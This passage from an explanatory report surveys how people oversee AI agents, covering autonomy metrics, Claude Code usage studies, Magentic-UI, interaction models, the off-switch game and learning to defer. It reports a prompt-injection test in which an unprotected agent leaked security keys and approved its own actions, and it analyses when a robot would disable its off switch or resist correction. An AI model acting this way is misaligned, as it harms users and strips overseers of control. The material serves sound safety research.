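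If the hotel's agent makes 50 consequential decisions and has to wait for approval at five of them, R is 5/50, or 0.1. If the company then drops the approvals for four page layouts and keeps the one for the guest database, R falls to 0.02. Human involvement appears to fall fivefold, although a person still approves the most dangerous step. R also depends on what counts as a decision. Including smaller decisions could raise the count for the same work to 100, which would halve R without changing anyone's role. R is also the same whether the engineer studies each request or approves it without reading it.

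It also leaves out people who steer an agent that never stops for them. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that continuously design and test machine-learning models for recommendation systems. When progress stalled, engineers added ideas, such as a type of model to try, to a file that the agents read. After one agent's eight attempts to improve results by adjusting the training method all failed, they listed failed directions for it to avoid and pointed it towards changing the model's structure. They also replaced a misleading measure of success, which had rewarded the agents for trivially easy click predictions. None of these interventions paused the work, so R would be zero, even though the engineers had changed what the agents were trying to achieve. An agent like this is also hard to place on the five-level scale, because it doesn't consult its user but still lets her intervene.

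Other measures count what people do. Lassiter and Bent report the share of tasks in which a supervisor steps in and the number of interventions per step. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) adds measures for people who share a web browser with an agent, including how many steps the person takes per agent step, how early or late the person takes them, and how often the person hands control back. The handback rate distinguishes a user who takes over to type a card number from one who gives up on the agent and finishes the booking alone. But counts don't show whether an intervention helped. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends documenting interventions and their effects so that people can later judge whether the interventions were appropriate.

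### How people divide the work in practice

Most of the detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions, some from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and others from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, where they could see only single actions.

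At the time, Claude Code asked permission for each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so in some of these interruptions users were contributing to the work as well as overseeing it.

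That interpretation is plausible, but there are others. Part of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people changing a default they never liked. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been keener to delegate from the start than those who gave up after ten. The study also covers only one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, where correctness is unusually easy to test.

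Among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The drop on harder tasks is a little worrying, although approving every step is least practical when there are hundreds of them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write), and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions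 and 20% of the execution decisions.

This is close to the division Shneiderman recommends, in which people control the aims and execution is heavily automated. When users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn; when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. But users who knew more about the subject also got more work out of each instruction, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. A long stretch of work without a person can therefore mean either that the person handed over the planning or that they gave precise instructions, and a single figure for "autonomy" would not distinguish between the two.

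The averages may overstate people's role in agents' work overall, because the June study excluded non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity. Having a model read transcripts is also an uncertain way to determine who made a decision. For example, if Claude proposes three approaches and the user types "the second one", the user made the decision but Claude chose the options.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Most single actions are routine, so we would expect even careful users to reject few of them. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more when an agent asks about the direction of the work.

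That month Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans, partly because human approvers in its own experiment had missed most of the dangerous commands. An automated checker now allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A new user who changes no settings therefore starts by delegating more than most experienced users did in February. The developer controls the default but not how closely anyone watches the agent, so autonomy is not purely the developer's design choice. Anthropic had concluded in February that the model, the user and the product determine it together.

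Figures from other companies are scarcer. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of Zafin's AIOS system, reports that a person had to steer, correct or guide the work an average of 2.9 times per software request, with a median of 2. Requests for one of its two products took more rounds of work than requests for the other (9.4 against 6.7) but needed slightly fewer interventions (2.6 against 3), so more rounds did not necessarily mean more interventions.

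### Widening autonomy in stages

The division can also change over time. A US Air Force system for fighter aircraft takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies call this adaptive automation, because the system changes the level of automation, and contrast it with adaptable automation, in which the operator changes it. In the few studies that compare the two, people generally performed better with adaptable automation and preferred it, although a busy operator may have no time to set the level.

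A regulator could change the level much more slowly, as evidence comes in. Suppose it let a company's AI system prescribe acne treatments from a short list of skin creams without a doctor's visit. The rules might require a physician to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

If each prescription counts as one decision, the intervention rate would drop from 1 to 0 at patient 101. The physician would still review each of the next 400 cases, but she could no longer stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. This loss is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a drug that could do serious harm within a day. The short list of treatments might protect patients as much as the physician did.

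The early stages can rule out common errors but not rare ones. If the physician noticed every bad prescription and found none among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 without an error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. Both figures assume the system stays the same. If the company replaced its model after patient 300, the earlier reviews would be much weaker evidence about the new model. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, tools or surroundings change.

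## How do interfaces let people steer an agent while it works?

People can redirect an agent only if its interface lets them. In *Humans in the Loop* (Stanford HAI, 2019), Ge Wang, who designs musical instruments and software at Stanford, proposed treating automation as the "selective inclusion of human participation" rather than the removal of people from a task. The designer then has to decide where a person's judgement would be useful or meaningful, and build the system to accept it.

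One of Wang's examples is splitting a recorded song into separate tracks for the voice, guitar, bass and drums. A "Big Red Button" system, as Wang calls it, takes the song and returns the tracks. If some of the snare drum ends up in the vocal track, the user can only try different input or change the software. Nick Bryan, a doctoral student of Wang's, built a system that shows the song as a picture, laid out by time and pitch. The user scribbles over the places where the voice is most prominent to guide the algorithm, then listens to the result and scribbles again. The marks can be rough because people are very good at picking a voice out of a mix.

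According to Wang, Bryan's tool outperformed competing tools that were fully automated. The algorithm's first attempt at separating the song only had to be good enough for the listener to hear what was still wrong.

Wang also argues that such a hybrid can do no worse than full automation, because the user can always let the system work alone. That is true only if the user knows when not to intervene. Automatic separation has also improved a great deal since Bryan's 2014 thesis, so the hybrid may no longer be more accurate. Wang's argument is stronger for tasks that have no single right output. A student in one of Wang's courses proposed a tool that rewrites legal documents in plainer language, with a slider for how much jargon to keep. A better model would write better versions at every setting, but the reader would still have to choose how much jargon to keep.

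### Agreeing on a plan

A web agent's work offers many more points at which to include a person than a song does. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that combines several of them. The prototype can browse the web, write and run code, and work with files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, can hand each step to a specialised agent or to the user, who is also on its list of agents.

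When the user enters a task, the Orchestrator first asks a question if the request seems unclear. It then drafts a plan, such as to find recent papers on a topic and list their titles and authors in a spreadsheet. The user can rewrite any step or send a message asking for changes, and the agents don't start until she accepts the plan.

Someone who asks an agent for a Surface laptop charger might see that its plan is to go to Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, she can change that step before the agent searches the wrong shop. Her request was clear, but she might not have thought to mention where to buy the charger until she saw the plan.

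Each step is a short instruction in English. A plan written as a computer program could include branches, such as looking for a train if the ferry is full, but many users couldn't read it. Mozannar and colleagues chose readability, so Magentic-UI's plans are lists without branches or parallel steps. The agents also sometimes do more within a step than its description suggests, so a user who accepts a plan doesn't know exactly what the agents will do. In three of the four sets of test tasks, the median plan had only two steps. Plans for a job like the hotel's booking software would be far longer, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing them may take too much effort.

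Other tools involve the person at different points. Cocoa, built for scientific research, lets the user assign each step of a plan to herself or to the agent, but the agent can't hand over to her unexpectedly once work starts. CowPilot, a browser extension, lets her pause and resume a web agent but has no shared plan. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator drafts a new plan if it finds during the work that the current one has failed, and asks the user to approve it.

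### Taking over, pausing and approving

Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser inside its own window. When the user clicks in that browser, the agent stops and she has control. She might pick a different seat on a shuttle bus or solve a CAPTCHA. The interface prompts her to tell the agent what she changed, and the agent continues when she sends a message. She can also pause the work without touching the browser, for example to change the remaining steps.

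The agent can also hand over to the user. It is instructed to do so when it needs clarification, or when it needs help after the other agents have tried and failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording of these instructions by testing the system informally, because they had no data on when to interrupt someone.

A separate check, the action guard, covers actions that the user might be unable to reverse. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent has to ask the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but it can scroll without asking. Clicking a button might be irreversible, since one button opens a menu and another pays for a flight, so a second AI model examines the proposed click and decides whether to ask the user.

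The guard also helps against attacks. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24, including fake browser updates and web pages containing instructions aimed at AI agents, and none worked with the default settings. When they switched the protections off, the agent followed planted instructions to give away private security keys. It also logged in to its own control page and approved its own actions, so the approval prompts no longer protected the user.

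### Tests with simulated and real users

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system with user simulators, models that play the part of a person. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, files and calculations, and on which people score about 92%. Working alone and using GPT-4o, the agent got 30.3% right. With a simulator that had a human-written solution plan for each question, it got 51.9% right, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

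The 21.6-point gain may overstate how effective a little human help is, because a good part of it could have come from the simulator answering questions itself. In 18% of tasks, the agent gave no final answer and the simulator answered instead. The simulator's solution plans often contained the answer, though Mozannar and colleagues tuned it not to reveal the answer to the agent. A second simulator had no solution plans but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. With this simulator, the agent's score rose to 42.6%, which might largely be the benefit of adding a better model.

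Mozannar and colleagues regard these gains as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. But people also get distracted and skim plans, so the gains could be smaller in practice.

Twelve people then each spent an hour with the system. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Nine found it easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it often.

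Participants edited plans mostly to add their own preferences. Many also wanted to change a plan later, after seeing what the agent had found, but this worked less reliably. One person complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Half thought that adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, though several wanted to approve payments.

Four people wanted to be able to suggest an alternative to an action, as well as accept or reject it. With only two buttons, a person can block a purchase but can't say what she would rather buy. Adding a text box would be a small change, but it would let her participate in the decision rather than only oversee it.

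Mozannar and colleagues didn't measure whether Magentic-UI made anyone more productive, which they say would take long controlled trials.

### Reviewing and undoing finished work

Several participants wanted the agent to work in the background while they did something else. One said that watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose". Magentic-UI supports this by running several tasks at once and putting a red dot beside any that needs the user's input. But users then have to judge finished work they didn't see the agent do.

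*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those sessions, people and agents together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. These counts exclude runs that had technical problems or ran out of time. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another person saw that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial site but decided to trust it.

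Participants found the agent's step-by-step record long and repetitive, so the researchers tested three shorter formats with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

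When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible page without showing that it read the right number there.

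For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked a specification to the full record, and compared it with the original. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged correctly 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. They took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one, though that difference could be chance in so small a study. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

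The ticks might have caused this false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick too. The list of assumptions looks more promising because it shows what the agent decided without asking. For example, the agent usually assumed that the family visiting the aquarium didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price. A local family could correct that in seconds if they saw it in a list, but they wouldn't find it by checking the arithmetic.

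Four of the original participants wanted to go back to the step where the agent went wrong, change it, and have the agent continue from there. This is hard to build because other people keep acting while the agent works. If the hotel's agent damages the live booking database, restoring this morning's copy would also delete every reservation guests have made since, and it wouldn't unsend any emails. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a virtual machine intended to make the work of agents that operate graphical interfaces verifiable and recoverable. Better undo could also reduce the number of approval prompts, since an agent has less need to ask before taking an action the user can reliably reverse.

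### A model that listens while it speaks

Eight of the twelve people who first tried Magentic-UI complained about delays. Thinking Machines argues that turn-taking is a further problem with most current AI models. A language model produces its output in small pieces called tokens, and it chooses each one using its context, which is the text, sound or images it has received and produced so far. In a turn-based system, the user's words enter the context only when her turn ends, and no new input enters it while the model answers. If the front-desk manager says "not for wedding parties" halfway through a spoken answer about booking rules, the model goes on explaining the wrong rule until it finishes or other software cuts it off.

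Most commercial voice systems rely on a separate program that detects speech and estimates when the speaker has finished. This program is much less intelligent than the model, so the system can't interrupt when the user says something false. The system also waits for speech before it responds. If someone asks it to count her push-ups, it might agree and then stay silent because she says nothing to start its next turn.

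In May 2026, Thinking Machines previewed TML-Interaction-Small, which it calls an interaction model. The model works in slices of 200 milliseconds. It takes in one slice of sound, video or text, produces one slice of output, which may be silence, and then repeats. The slices alternate in a single sequence:

input₁, output₁, input₂, output₂, input₃, output₃, …

Each slice of output can depend on everything before it, including what the user has just said and what the model was saying at the time. A ten-second answer takes 50 slices, so if the manager objects halfway through, the model can change its answer in any of the roughly 25 remaining slices. Because every slice lasts equally long, the model can also use the sequence to track time.

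The model has to be fast enough to keep up. It does only light processing on sound and images first, where many models pass them through large separate networks, and Thinking Machines trained the parts that handle them from scratch together with the main model. Ordinary server software would slow things down by repeating some setup work for each of the five requests a second, so the company's server keeps each conversation in memory and appends the new slices. The model has 276 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 12 billion at a time. The company's larger models are still too slow for this.

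The interaction model sends the whole conversation to a background model when something needs longer thought. The background model can reason at length and use tools. For example, the manager might ask how many of next year's bookings a new rule would affect. The interaction model can keep discussing the rule with her while the background model searches the records, and it brings in the results at a suitable point as they arrive.

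This arrangement doesn't fully solve the problem of steering an agent. The model that talks works in 200-millisecond slices, but the background model does the work that most resembles an agent's. If the manager changes her mind during the search, her correction has to reach the background model in time to be useful. The two models share their context, but Thinking Machines says it has only "scratched the surface" of how they can work together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), published eight days after the preview, offers $100,000 grants and lists live steering of agents on long tasks as an open problem.

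### How the interaction model scored

Thinking Machines published its model's scores alongside scores for OpenAI's and Google's voice models. "Minimal" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0 (minimal) | GPT-realtime-2.0 (xhigh) | Gemini-3.1-flash-live (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking latency in seconds (lower is better) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
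| FD-bench v1.5 (handling interruptions and other speech) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Audio MultiChallenge (intelligence and following instructions) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |
| QIVD (spoken questions about video) | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (following written instructions) | 89.7 | 89.6 | 95.2 | 85.8 |

FD-bench v1.5 tests how a model reacts when the user interrupts, murmurs agreement or talks to somebody else, and when other people speak in the background. TML-Interaction-Small leads by a wide margin, and more reasoning barely improves GPT-realtime-2.0's score. But GPT-realtime-2.0 at its xhigh setting follows instructions better than TML-Interaction-Small, and both Gemini and GPT-realtime-2.0 answer questions about video slightly better than it does, even with minimal reasoning. The background model can close some of these gaps. On BigBench Audio, a reasoning test, TML-Interaction-Small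 scores 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model, close to the 96.6% that GPT-realtime-2.0 scores with high reasoning.

Thinking Machines also wrote two tests for abilities that existing benchmarks did not measure. TimeSpeak tests whether a model speaks at times the user has set. In one example, a user practising her breathing asks for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds until she says stop. CueSpeak tests whether a model responds at the right moment to something the user says, for example when a speaker slips into another language. To get full marks, the model must respond while the user is still speaking. In both tests, another language model judges the answers, and an answer counts only if it has the right meaning and comes at the right time.

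*Turn-Based AI Harnesses Limit Collaboration* (2026), a summary of the announcement, reports that TML-Interaction-Small scored 64.7 on TimeSpeak, against 4.3 for OpenAI's model, and 81.7 on CueSpeak, against 2.9. These gaps show that the new design can do something that turn-taking mostly rules out. They are weak evidence of which model is better at work that both can do.

Both models did much worse when they had to watch for the right moment. TML-Interaction-Small counted exercise repetitions to within one of the correct number in 35.4% of videos, compared with 1.3% for OpenAI's model. On a test where a model must speak up when a video reveals the answer to a question, TML-Interaction-Small scored 33.5, while a model that never speaks scores 25.

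### Do people contribute more to a faster model?

Thinking Machines believes that turn-taking limits how much of a person's knowledge, intent and judgement can reach a model. It compares turn-taking to settling a crucial disagreement by email. If that is right, people should be able to contribute more when they can interrupt the model.

The idea is plausible, but it holds only if people now hold back useful input, if they would share it given the chance, and if the work would improve as a result. None of the benchmarks tests any of these conditions. FD-bench v1.5, for example, plays recorded audio to the model, so no one is present to contribute.

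The sessions with Magentic-UI offer some evidence for both sides. Participants had more to say once they saw what the agent had found, and they struggled to change its course. A model that took in corrections immediately would probably have helped them. But many wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, and a model that can respond within half a second is not much use to people while they are away.

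Thinking Machines quotes another developer, which found that its own model's benefits were less clear when people worked with it interactively, partly because some of them found it too slow. A faster model might have kept them involved. But the developer also said that the model did better at coding when it worked autonomously for long periods, so their involvement may have been unnecessary.

A faster conversation could also lead people to contribute less. The manager can study a written plan for five minutes before she answers, but in live conversation she may agree to something just to keep the conversation moving. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest studying interfaces that make reviewers stop and think before they accept an answer.

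In May, Thinking Machines promised a limited preview of its interaction models within months and a wider release later in 2026. Its main releases since then have been other kinds of model. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) introduced a general model in July that anyone can download and adapt, and mentioned the interaction system only as something the company had previewed. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) covers the company's November release, an open model small enough to run on a laptop.

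Semafor pointed out in May that the largest AI companies could follow with something similar, and OpenAI did in July with GPT-Live, which lets ChatGPT listen and talk at the same time (Sweezy, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*). In September, OpenAI made the model available to other developers (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Like the interaction model, GPT-Live-1 can pass harder reasoning and actions to other models.

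There doesn't yet seem to be a published trial of whether people contribute more, or get better results, with either company's model. Researchers could now run one with GPT-Live-1. They might ask hotel managers to design booking rules, some with a turn-based model and some with one they can interrupt, and count how many of the final rules came from the managers. Front-desk staff who didn't know which model was used for which rules could then judge whether any extra contributions had made the rules better.

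## When should an AI stop and ask?

Even with a good interface, a person can correct an agent only while she is paying attention to it. The rest of the time, the agent has to decide when to interrupt her.

One approach is to calculate when an interruption is worthwhile. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz wanted to combine both sides of the debate between Maes and Shneiderman, with software that sometimes takes the initiative and sometimes leaves it to the user. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it opened her calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

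Suppose an unwanted calendar causes the user 4 units of annoyance, having to open a wanted one by hand also causes 4, and answering a question causes 1. If p is the probability that she wants the calendar, the expected annoyance is 4(1 − p) if LookOut opens it, 4p if it does nothing, and 1 if it asks. So LookOut should do nothing when p is below 0.25, open the calendar when p is above 0.75, and ask in between. If a question caused 2 units of annoyance, asking would never be the best choice. If a question still caused 1 but an unwanted calendar caused 10, perhaps because the user was concentrating on something else, asking would be best when p was between 0.25 and 0.9.

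How disruptive a question is also depends on when it comes. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before turning to their calendars, and found that this time increased with the length of the message, up to a point. LookOut therefore waited before offering help. When it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An agent could similarly prepare a database change but wait to apply it until someone has time to review it.

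### What a question is worth

The same reasoning applies to agents whose mistakes cost far more than an unwanted window. Let U be the worth of a proposed action to the person, which is negative if the action would harm her. The agent doesn't know U, but it has beliefs about it. Without asking, it can act, which is worth E[U] on average, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Its better option is worth max(E[U], 0). If it asks someone who allows the action exactly when U is positive, the result is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. The gain from asking is therefore

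E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

less the cost of the interruption.

Before that cost is subtracted, the gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. But the gain can be zero. If the hotel's agent thinks a new page layout is worth between 5 and 15, it is quite uncertain about the value, yet it would go ahead whatever the answer. A question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the agent does. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar test to current agents, which ask only if they expect a question to both reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve their later actions.

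Suppose a database change has a 0.8 probability of working, which is worth +10, and a 0.2 probability of corrupting the group bookings, which is worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking a reliable engineer first raises this to 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops the change whenever it would do harm. The gain is 4, so the agent should ask if the value lost by interrupting her is less than 4.

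A real engineer will miss some bad changes. If she always allows good changes but stops bad ones only with probability h, asking is worth 8 − 4(1 − h), and the gain from asking falls to 4h. In Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts, people missed most of the dangerous commands. A similar miss rate here would put h below 0.5 and the gain below 2. If she also blocks good changes with probability f, the gain is 4h − 8f, so asking does more harm than good when f is more than half of h.

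These calculations assume she can only say yes or no. If she could replace each bad change with a different one worth 6, asking a reliable engineer would be worth 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and the gain would rise from 4 to 5.2. An open question can therefore be worth more than an approval prompt about the same change, though it probably takes longer to answer. An interruption can even be a benefit. The front-desk manager may want to be asked about the rules for guests, even when the agent would have guessed her answer. The formula can count this as a gain, but only if the designer remembers to include it.

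### The off-switch game

The value of asking also affects whether an agent has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is.

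Waiting carries no penalty in this game, so the robot's incentive to wait is the gain derived above. If the person chooses rationally, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it believes the action could be either good or bad. To the robot, being switched off is evidence that the action would have been a mistake.

This depends on the person's choice being informative. In the database example, if the engineer switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, compared with 4 for acting. A robot that modelled her this way would treat the switch as a random hazard, like lightning, and would do better to disable it.

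The game is a simple case of an assistance game, which the same four researchers introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. This gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming either as a goal. For example, the manager might handle a wedding booking slowly and by hand so the agent can see what she checks. Finding the best strategy for both players can take a lot of computation, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows how a robot can solve the game exactly while running, for a class of problems where one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

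The main objection is that an agent's reason to defer disappears as it becomes certain. Suppose the agent's probability that the database change is good rises from 0.8 to 0.99. Acting is then worth 9.7 and asking a reliable engineer is worth 9.9, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption reduces the value by more than 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a completely certain robot will wait for a person only if that person is perfectly rational, since the person can't improve on the robot's decision and might make a mistake.

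This works only if the agent's beliefs are accurate, because the agent uses them to calculate the gain from asking. If the true probability is 0.8 but the agent believes it is 0.99, it will skip a question that is actually worth 4. An overconfident agent therefore fails to ask in the cases where a person could help most.

The reason to defer also disappears if the person makes too many mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also model an adult who is less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. With one setting of that model, the engineer would allow the good database change 62% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time. Waiting for her would be worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting without her.

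They combine the two conditions in one formula. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the person's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's worth, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, but only to the extent that her choices reflect the action's worth.

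Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. The researchers also point out that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. A robot with other ways to learn about U might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

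*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds Carey's objection that a robot with wrong starting beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in an assistance game. The robot also can't learn both her values and her rationality just by watching her, because the same behaviour fits several explanations. For example, an engineer who approves a harmful change may have wanted it or misread it.

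All this is a good reason to build agents that can estimate their own uncertainty, but that doesn't seem enough to keep an off switch working. Controls outside the agent's reach would be safer, because they work whatever the agent believes.

### Learning when to hand over

Deferral means handing a decision to a person instead of making it. In many settings, such as reading medical scans, the system faces a long series of similar cases, and developers can train it to recognise which ones to hand over. David Madras and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name "learning to defer".

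The developers train two things together. A predictor m gives an answer m(x) to each case x, and a rule r decides who handles the case, with r(x) = 0 for the predictor and r(x) = 1 for the person. If y is the right answer, a(x) is the person's answer and c is the cost of her time, training aims to minimise the average of

(1 − r(x)) · 1[m(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · (1[a(x) ≠ y] + c)

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Each case therefore counts either the predictor's error or the person's error plus her time. The best rule hands a case over only when the person's probability of error, plus c, is lower than the predictor's.

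A rule for when to hand a case to a person needs to model the person's errors as well as the predictor's. Suppose that half of a hospital's scans come from an old machine and are blurry. The predictor is right on 70% of these and the radiologist on 60%. On the sharp scans, the predictor is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 99%. A system that hands over the scans it is least sure of would send her the blurry ones, and overall accuracy would be 77.5%, worse than the 82.5% the predictor achieves alone. Sending her the sharp scans would give 84.5%, even though the predictor is more confident about those.

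Training the predictor and the rule together also lets the predictor specialise in the cases it will handle, because it doesn't have to be good at those the rule will send to the person.

The loss above is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between values, while standard training improves a model in small steps. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduces a smooth substitute. It treats "ask the person" as one more answer the system can give, and rewards that answer on training examples where the person was right. The paper proves that minimising the substitute also minimises the true loss, provided the model can represent any function.

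Real models are more limited. For these, *Who Should Predict?* (2023) offers a substitute that still finds an error-free combination of predictor and rule, if the model can represent one. Later work, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), covers choosing among several experts, who may be people or other models and may differ in cost.

This is difficult to apply to an agent like the hotel's. A hospital may have thousands of old scans with both the radiologist's reading and the eventual diagnosis. The hotel's engineer has never reviewed thousands of comparable database changes, and her accuracy may be lower on the fortieth request of the day than on the first. The agent also has to work out what to ask, whereas a system that reads scans only has to pass on the scan.

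### How often current agents ask

Anthropic's February study of how people use Claude Code examined why it stops to ask. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or diagnostic information, 13% to clarify vague or incomplete requests, 12% to get missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so it may have some sense of when it is uncertain.

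But Claude itself sorted these stops into categories, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures don't measure how often it should have asked but didn't.

To test whether an agent will ask for missing information, researchers remove a detail from its task. The results differ greatly between models. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each completed 100 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

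Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, also counted needless questions. They gave agents two versions of each data-science task, one complete and one missing a crucial detail. The missing detail was which column of a table to predict in 51 tasks, and how the answer would be scored in another 61. For example, a task about bicycle rentals had two plausible columns to predict, labelled only "val_1" and "val_2".

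When they weren't invited to ask questions, five agents predicted the wrong thing in 39–63% of the tasks with two plausible columns. On the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the sum of the two columns. It explicitly noted the ambiguity in its written reasoning in 64% of the tasks with two plausible columns, but never invited the user to correct its choice in its final answers.

The researchers then allowed the agent one question per task and tested two prompts. In the permissive prompt, they told the agent only that it could ask. In the strict prompt, they added that it should ask only if it couldn't solve the task otherwise, and that needless questions carried a penalty. An ideal agent would ask in every incomplete task and in none of the complete ones.

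| Model and missing detail | Permissive, incomplete tasks | Permissive, complete tasks | Strict, incomplete tasks | Strict, complete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, what to predict | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4, how it is scored | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, what to predict | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, how it is scored | 100% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, what to predict | 100% | 100% | 67% | 2% |
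| Claude Haiku 4.5, how it is scored | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

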